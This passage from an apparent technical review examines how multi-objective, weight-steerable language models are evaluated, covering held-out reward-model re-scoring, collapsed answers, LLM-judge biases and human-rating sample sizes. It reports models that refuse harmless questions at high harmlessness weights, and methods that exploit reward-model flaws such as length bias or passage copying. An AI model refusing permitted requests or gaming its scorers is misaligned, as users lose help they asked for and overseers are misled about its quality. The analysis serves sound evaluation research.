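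Under the training reward models, the refusals looked like one end of an ordinary trade-off, with less helpfulness and more harmlessness. Under the held-out reward models, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front was worse on both axes than points nearer the middle. Users who asked for more harmlessness got answers that were less helpful and no safer.

All the methods had the same problem, so it gives little evidence about which is best. But it affects every measure in the earlier sections. Refusals of harmless questions widened the span and raised the hypervolume, and they improved the requested-weight return at the harmlessness end.

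Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a model that refuses everything would also do well on harmlessness there, and the test would not show that it refuses to discuss harmless topics such as yogurt. A test set for harmlessness should therefore include harmless prompts.

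The scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant, so a change of sign or a score of −1 doesn't by itself mean that an answer is bad. A clearer test is whether each scorer ranks the refusal above or below a plain answer to the same question.

### What the re-scoring leaves open

A held-out scorer is independent of the training scorer only to the extent that their training data differ. Many public reward models learn from the same few collections of comparisons, of which HH-RLHF is one of the most widely used. Two reward models trained on overlapping data can share a bias towards long answers or a polite tone, and a method that exploits this bias would keep its lead under both. Although a change in ranking under a held-out scorer shows that something is wrong, an unchanged ranking shows only that the lead doesn't depend on errors specific to the training scorer.

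The check also covered only one pair of objectives, with one new scorer for each. MAESTRO's largest percentage lead over Bone Soups is on humour and helpfulness, where a classifier scores the humour. If any of the scorers is easy to exploit, the humour classifier is a strong candidate, so a second humour scorer would have been the most useful addition.

A disagreement between two scorers doesn't show which is right. Anyone who reads the answer in the yogurt case can tell, but reading answers won't settle a difference of 0.2 in average helpfulness, so the evaluator needs ratings from people.

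### Answers that score well and read badly

Some failures are easy to detect without a second reward model. Gu and colleagues counted collapsed answers, the repetitive or very short ones mentioned earlier, such as one that repeats "How are you?" or one that stops after "Sure, here it is:". These are the shares of flagged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged over the weight vectors:

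| Model or method | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before any fine-tuning | 18.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset | 35.7% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 49.7% |
| RiC | 41.9% |
| MORLHF | 35.4% |
| Rewarded soup | 31.3% |
| MODPO | 14.0% |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% |

RiC and multi-objective decoding have the two highest rates, although RiC came second on hypervolume and multi-objective decoding came last. Average reward-model scores are evidently a poor indicator of whether the text has broken down.

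In the table, MORLHF and the rewarded soup collapse about as often as the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the high rates don't seem to show that training exploited the scorers. Since MORLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, its collapse probably comes from that stage rather than from the reward.

Gu and colleagues offer another explanation, that weighted sums teach the model conflicting patterns, but their own ablation is evidence against it. The rate was 6.7% when they picked a small training set by weighted sum and 6.1% when they picked it by their own method. Training on the whole dataset gave 35.7%, so most of the reduction came from using a small, highly scored training set.

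The rule is also crude, since it would flag a short, correct refusal such as "No, I can't" and perhaps a list that repeats a phrase on purpose. The untrained model's 18.6% is a useful baseline, because a trained model that stays near it has not obviously become worse.

Luo and colleagues claim more directly that trained methods are more prone than methods without training to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving meaningful answers. Their own method, MATO, steers an existing language model as it writes, without training, by comparing the model's predictions with and without a description of each objective. They tested it on helpfulness and humour at six weight vectors, against MORLHF, RiC and multi-objective decoding, which they trained on the same two scorers they used for testing. The trained methods had smooth, well-spread fronts but generally scored lower than the methods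 without training.

Their example is a request for a story about nuclear physics. With 70% of the weight on humour, the MORLHF model repeatedly writes that it isn't an expert and isn't sure it should try. RiC writes a few sentences about the Big Bang and adds that this may not be the kind of story the user wanted. MATO writes a comic story about a scientist who tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy.

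The example fits what is known about the humour classifier, since hesitant, chatty replies are brief and casual without being funny. But it is one prompt, chosen by researchers whose own method is in the group that looks better. The scores are also evidence against exploitation, because a method that exploits a scorer should get high scores with bad answers, and the trained methods mostly got lower scores. Poor training would explain both the low scores and the odd answers. Scoring the same answers with a second humour model would help to decide between exploitation and poor training.

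### A protocol for re-scoring

Re-scoring takes little compute compared with training the models and generating the answers. An evaluator who has saved 22,000 answers per method only has to run another reward model over them. Publishing the answers lets others re-score them with future reward models.

The evaluator should choose the scorers before looking at results, with at least two held-out scorers for each objective besides the training scorer. They should differ in their training data and in the language model they are built on, and the report should list both for each scorer. Yang and colleagues set a partial precedent by using two reward models for summary quality, trained on different datasets. But they trained against each model in turn and did not use either to check the other.

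The evaluator can put the scorers on a common scale using the starting model's average score and standard deviation, as for the requested-weight return. The standard deviation should come from several answers to each prompt, so that it doesn't include differences between prompts.

Three scorers for each of two objectives give nine possible plots. For each plot, the evaluator computes the front, the hypervolume and the requested-weight return, then ranks the methods. Kendall's tau can summarise how well two rankings agree. The report should also give the winner's smallest lead across the nine plots, because a method can stay first while its lead almost disappears.

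Gains normally shrink somewhat when measured by a held-out scorer. Suppose the training scorer and a held-out scorer have a correlation of c on the starting model's answers. By the simplified calculation used earlier for the length of a front, training on the first scorer alone raises its average by 1/β and the held-out average by c/β. With a correlation of 0.6, a method would keep 60% of its gain even without overfitting. This share is the same for every method in the calculation, so if most methods keep about 60% of their gains and one keeps 15%, that method has probably overfitted to the training scorer.

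An evaluator can compare reward models that use different scales by counting how often each one ranks the trained model's answer above the starting model's answer to the same prompt. If the reward model used in training ranks the trained answer higher on 95% of prompts and two held-out reward models do so on 55%, most of the apparent improvement is in doubt. The evaluator should compute these rates separately at each weight vector, since reward model errors are likely to matter most at the ends of the front.

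The prompts most worth reading are those on which the scorers disagree most. Reading a few dozen from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF would probably have revealed the yogurt refusals. The results should also include the rate of collapsed answers for both the preference-conditioned model and the starting model.

Held-out scorers lose their value if developers use them to choose checkpoints, learning rates or penalties, because selection is also a form of optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises also testing the finished system on held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, since a high reward-model score is not enough.

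## Whether the scores reflect human judgment

Every measure so far relies on the scorers' numbers. Whether those numbers reflect what people want depends on three separate things: whether each scorer ranks answers as people do on its objective, whether people notice when a model's average score rises, and whether users who state a weight vector prefer the answers the model gives for it.

He et al. acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but they use reward models as a stand-in because these models learn from people's choices. That argument supports the claim about order, but it does not show that people notice the gains or that the weights have the effect users expect.

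### What agreement with people establishes

Benchmarks for reward models, such as the RM-Bench subsets mentioned earlier, usually measure agreement as accuracy, the share of pairs in which the answer people prefer gets the higher score. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the benchmark contains. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two answers differ by 2 points, a perfect scorer matches one person's choice 88% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, it matches only 55%. Benchmarks often pair a good answer with a clearly worse one, but two competing methods often give answers of similar quality. High benchmark accuracy doesn't show that a scorer can separate two methods whose fronts lie close together.

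A scorer can also agree with people for the wrong reason. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, by Liu and Yan (2026), examines preference data in which the preferred answer does worse on some other criterion. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of comparisons between answers, people preferred the longer answer in 57% of pairs, so a scorer that only counted words would beat guessing by seven percentage points.

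Training can amplify such a small tendency. Liu and Yan use a ratio to estimate whether training on a dataset will make a second criterion worse. They divide the total improvement on that criterion in pairs where the preferred answer does better on it by the total harm in pairs where it does worse, and a ratio below 1 predicts that training will make it worse. If shorter answers count as better and the average length difference were the same in both kinds of pair, HelpSteer2's ratio would be 43/57, or 0.75, so a model trained on it would tend to write longer answers. In their experiments, the ratio correctly separated five datasets that needed a correction from one that did not.

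Scores also agree less with human judgment on answers that a model has learned to give because they score well. In a simplified calculation, an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. In randomly chosen pairs, the higher-scoring answer is the better one 75% of the time. In pairs drawn from the top-scoring 1% of answers, this falls to about 59%, because the scores are close together and much of the difference between them is error. Methods trained hard against a scorer produce such answers, so evaluators should measure agreement on the trained models' own answers.

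Best-of-n sampling, one of the baselines used by Zhou and colleagues, is an extreme case. In their question-answering experiments, the same reward models picked its answers and scored them, and it far outscored every trained method. Zhou and colleagues call it an unfair oracle and leave it out of the main comparison. The same concern applies less strongly to the two methods they kept, because both also trained on some of the reward models that scored them.

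### Why people may not notice a higher average

Even if the scorer is perfect, average scores can be misleading. Suppose method A's average score is 0.5 above method B's, and the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly on every prompt. If A is 0.5 better on every prompt, people prefer its answers 62% of the time. If A is 5 points better on a tenth of the prompts and equal on the rest, the average gain is the same, but people prefer its answers only 55% of the time.

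The average can even favour the method that people choose less often. If method A scores 1 point lower than method B on 80% of prompts and 6 points higher on the other 20%, its average is 0.4 higher, yet people prefer its answers only 41% of the time. Whether A is better depends on whether the large gains matter more than the frequent small losses. They might for harmlessness, since one dangerous answer can outweigh many slightly stiff ones.

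A win rate is the share of prompts on which people pick one method's answer over the other's, so it shows how often users would notice a difference. An average score shows how large the differences are on the scorer's scale. Reporting both lets readers see when they lead to different conclusions.

### Whether the weights mean what users mean

A scorer can measure its objective correctly and still steer the model towards answers that few people would choose. In the question-answering task of Zhou and colleagues, models answer questions from a supplied passage, and one objective is factual accuracy. Its scorer gives +1 for each piece of the answer without a factual error and −1 for each piece with one. When this objective had a high weight, some models learned to copy the passage. A person judging only accuracy would also rate a copied passage highly, because copying adds no errors, but people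 who ask for an accurate answer usually still want their question answered.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, question whether weights are a sensible way to express preferences. They write that users seldom state explicit weights and that it is hard to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" implies. Their method instead maximises one primary objective while keeping the preference rate on each of the others above a floor. For example, a floor of 0.6 on safety requires that, on average, people would judge the model's answer safer than a comparison model's at least 60% of the time.

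Raters can check directly whether a model meets a floor of this kind, but not whether an answer is 40% safe. Agnihotri and colleagues apply the floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the rate, because estimates from limited data can be too high, which would leave the deployed model below the floor.

### How researchers have checked steerable models

The table shows who or what judged the answers in four studies of steerable models.

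| Study | What judged the trade-offs | Other checks | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (MODPO) | GPT-4 for harmlessness, an older GPT-3.5 model for helpfulness; reward models for question answering | Simulated preferences from two reward models | None |
| Guo and colleagues (CPO) | GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Examples of answers | CPO's own answers only |
| He and colleagues (MOC) | Reward models | Examples of answers | None |
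| Luo and colleagues (MATO) | Reward models, at six weight vectors | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at equal weights only | None |

None of these studies had people compare two methods' answers to the same request. Lee and colleagues went further than most by re-scoring their answers with new reward models, but those models may share the original ones' faults.

Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. In one experiment they avoid the problem by treating two public reward models as the source of truth, using them both to relabel the training data and to score the results. This tests whether a method can recover known preferences from comparisons, but the simulated people necessarily agree with the scorer because both are the same reward models.

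The MODPO experiments on real preference data used LLM judges and reported win rates, meaning how often each judge scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but its content policy ruled out judging helpfulness on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so text-davinci-003 judged helpfulness. MODPO's front of win rates was better than that of the separately trained MORLHF models.

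Win rates against a common opponent show the difference between two methods only indirectly. If MODPO beat the starting model 80% of the time and MORLHF beat it 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that MODPO would beat MORLHF 57% of the time. But people might prefer one method's answers for reasons that don't affect comparisons with the starting model, so comparing the two methods directly is more reliable.

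Guo and colleagues had people rate a sample of CPO's answers on the same three benchmarks that GPT-4 had scored:

| Benchmark | Human average | GPT-4 average | Reported similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (MT-Bench) | 7.05 | 7.11 | 91% |
| Honesty (HaluEval 2.0) | 8.55 | 8.66 | 94% |
| Harmlessness (HackaPrompt) | 7.11 | 7.30 | 98% |

The averages are close, and GPT-4's is slightly higher each time. They don't show that GPT-4 and the raters agreed on individual answers, because errors in both directions would cancel. The similarity figures might show this, depending on how similarity was calculated. If it is one minus the average gap between two ratings as a share of a ten-point scale, two raters who each picked 7 or 8 at random would reach 95%.

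The human ratings matter more here than they would elsewhere because GPT-4 also supplied the helpfulness and honesty ratings in CPO's training data, and many of the harmlessness ratings. But people didn't rate the other methods' answers, so CPO's lead still depends on GPT-4's scores. The human averages also correspond to the highest setting on each benchmark, so they can't show whether people see a difference between answers to a request for 3 and answers to a request for 5.

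Luo and colleagues used LLM judges on a separate task, in which all preferences had equal weight. The judges scored answers to 945 queries, each with four stated preferences, from 1 to 5 on each preference. Because the weights didn't vary, the only evidence about steering comes from the reward-model scores described earlier.

The judges also scored the leading methods close together. With an 8-billion-parameter model, MATO met all four preferences on 75% of queries, against 74% for the runner-up, OPAD, and 70% for a plain prompt that listed the preferences. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the one-point lead over OPAD means little unless the two methods succeeded on almost exactly the same queries. Luo and colleagues report that the second judge ranked the methods consistently with the first, which makes a quirk of one judge less likely but doesn't rule out a bias that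 both share.

### Biases in LLM judges

LLM judges are cheap and can be prompted to score a single objective, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers written in a style like their own.

Position is the easiest bias to remove. Suppose people prefer A's answers 55% of the time, and the judge's bias adds 0.4 to the Bradley–Terry score of whichever answer comes first. If A always comes first, the judge picks it 65% of the time. If the evaluator runs every comparison in both orders and averages the results, the rate returns to 55%. Zhou and colleagues instead tell the judge in their prompts not to let the order affect its judgment, which is weaker than swapping the answers.

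Length bias is harder to remove, because changing the weights often changes the length of the answers. The CPO paper shows answers to a request for the opening paragraph of a story about someone who wakes up able to time travel. They are about 60, 155 and 230 words long at helpfulness settings of 3, 4 and 5. The longest hints at time travel only in its last two sentences. Someone who wanted an opening paragraph could reasonably prefer the shortest, but a judge that rewards length would record a smooth rise in helpfulness.

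An evaluator can test whether a lead comes from length by computing the win rate only on pairs of similar length, for example within 10% of each other. A win rate that falls to 50% on those pairs suggests that length explains the lead. The test can also hide a real advantage, because some questions need long answers, so raters should look at a sample of the excluded pairs.

Asking a judge to pick an overall winner creates a different problem when the weights vary. In the first section's example, the detailed answer was better at equal weights, but the cautious one was better when harmlessness had 80% of the weight. A judge that weighs the two qualities equally would pick the detailed answer both times, so it would mark down a model that followed the user's weights and gave the cautious answer in the second case.

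Stating the weights in the judge's prompt helps only partly, since nobody can tell whether the judge interprets 80% harmlessness as the user would. It is more reliable to ask about one objective at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did, and combine the answers afterwards. They told the judge to ignore helpfulness when scoring harmlessness, and to ignore harm when scoring helpfulness. In both cases they also told it to try to avoid equal scores. Forcing a choice between equally good answers adds noise, so it would be better to allow ties and report how many there were.

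### Building a front from human choices

Human raters can replace the reward models on both axes of the plot. For each prompt and weight vector, a rater sees two methods' answers in random order, without the methods' names, and picks the one that is better on a single objective. The instructions have to define that objective carefully. For harmlessness, they should specify whether refusing a harmless question counts as safer or as no different, or raters will judge such refusals inconsistently.

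The evaluator then fits a scale for each objective to these choices. Each method at each weight vector is one item, and its strength on an objective replaces the reward score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The evaluator sets the starting model's strengths to zero and finds the strengths for the other items that make the recorded choices most likely. An item's strengths are its coordinates on the plot. Dominance and hypervolume work as before, with the advantage that a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% win rate on either axis. Agnihotri and colleagues define dominance similarly, by comparing how often each model's answers would be preferred to those of a common comparison model on each objective.

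Suppose that at equal weights raters pick C's answer over S's 58% of the time on helpfulness and 47% of the time on harmlessness. In log-odds, C is 0.32 ahead on helpfulness and 0.12 behind on harmlessness, so neither point appears to dominate the other. But with 783 comparisons per objective, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 on either side, so C's lead on helpfulness is clear while its deficit on harmlessness could be zero.

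The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p, it is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The last column multiplies this by 22, for eleven weight vectors and two objectives:

| True win rate | Gap on the fitted scale | Comparisons per test | Comparisons per rival |
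|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,904 | about 108,000 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 783 | about 17,200 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 194 | about 4,300 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 85 | about 1,900 |

At two minutes each, 17,200 comparisons with one rival would take about 570 hours of rating, while Lee and colleagues needed about 9 GPU hours to train MAESTRO once. This difference may explain why human studies are so rare, although a developer who only wants to detect a 60% win rate needs about 140 hours of rating.

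These totals are based on a 5% false-positive rate for each test separately. If the two methods were equally good everywhere and the 22 tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be about 68%. Dividing the 5% level by 22 keeps this chance below 5% but raises the total to about 33,000 comparisons.

A claim that one model matches another needs the stricter test described earlier. Here, that means showing that raters pick the rival's answer less than, say, 55% of the time on both objectives at every weight vector. All 22 checks must pass, so each needs a very high chance of passing when the methods are equal. For an 80% chance that all of them pass, each check needs about 1,570 comparisons, for roughly 34,500 in total. That is about twice as many as it takes to look for a difference of the same size at each weight vector.

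To reach the same precision, comparing each method with the starting model, as Zhou and colleagues did, takes far more ratings than comparing the two methods directly. When the win rates are near 50%, it takes four times as many, because each of the two comparisons needs twice as many ratings. If both methods beat the starting model 85% of the time, it takes nearly eight times as many, because the size of a gap is harder to estimate as the win rate approaches 100%.

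### Cheaper designs

The simplest way to reduce the number of human comparisons is to test fewer weight vectors. Testing only the two ends and the middle of the front takes about 4,700 comparisons per rival at a 55% win rate. The ends are a sensible choice because scorer errors are likely to matter most there, and the middle shows whether the model really offers a compromise. Results for the rest of the front would still depend on the reward models.

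Another option is to let an LLM judge label every pair, have people label a random subset, and use the subset to correct the judge:

estimate = λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs) + (people's win rate on the subset − λ × judge's win rate on the subset).

Suppose the judge picks method A on 62% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 of those pairs, the judge picks A 61% of the time and people pick it 55%. If the judge's terms are weighted by λ = 0.7, the estimate is 0.434 + 0.55 − 0.427, or 55.7%. The judge's tendency to favour A cancels out because it appears in both judge terms. As long as the subset is random, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor.

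A poor judge saves little, however. If the judge errs equally in both directions and its labels cost almost nothing, the best λ is 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs on which the judge and a single rater agree:

| Agreement with one rater | Human comparisons per test | Human comparisons per rival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 713 | about 15,700 |
| 75% | 587 | about 12,900 |
| 85% | 399 | about 8,800 |
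| 95% | 149 | about 3,300 |

A judge reduces the need for human comparisons less when people disagree with each other. If 70% of people would pick the same answer on a typical pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice matches one rater only 70% of the time, and two raters match each other only 58% of the time. The best possible judge would then cut the human comparisons needed by only 16%. Correcting a judge therefore helps most on clear differences, which need few ratings anyway.

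### When raters disagree

The count of 783 assumes independent comparisons. Having three people rate each pair doesn't triple the information, because their choices on the same pair tend to agree. It is usually better to collect ratings on new prompts and repeat only a few pairs to measure how often raters disagree.

Raters also consistently differ in their preferences. Suppose 20 people make 39 comparisons each, and their individual rates of picking method A vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the overall win rate is then 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 if everyone had the same rate, which is too large to reliably distinguish a true win rate of 55% from 50%. With 200 people making about four comparisons each, the standard error is 1.9 points.

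An overall win rate of 55% can mean that everyone slightly prefers A or that 55% of people strongly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B. The difference matters here because developers build conditioned models for people who disagree. If people split because they weight the objectives differently, that supports offering a choice of weights. If they disagree about which answer is more helpful, no weight vector can express the difference, and the model may need separate objectives for the two kinds of help. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by recording which rater made each choice.

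### Testing the weights with the people who set them

A front built from human choices doesn't show that users get what they asked for. A study can test this by having participants set the weights, write a request, and compare two answers from the same model, one generated with their weights and one with different weights. If the model follows the weights as users understand them, participants should pick the answer generated with their own weights more than half the time.

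The same participants can compare two methods at the weights they chose. Asking them to pick an overall winner is reasonable here, because they know what they wanted from those weights.

The number of comparisons needed to detect a difference in helpfulness depends on how far apart the settings are. LambdaMix's average helpfulness score varied by 1.93 across the eleven weight vectors, or about 0.19 per step. If the scorer's units matched the Bradley–Terry scale, people comparing answers from the two ends of the range would pick the one from the higher-scoring setting as more helpful 87% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough to detect the difference. For neighbouring settings, the rate would be about 55%, which would take roughly 800 comparisons to detect, and an individual user would probably not notice the change.
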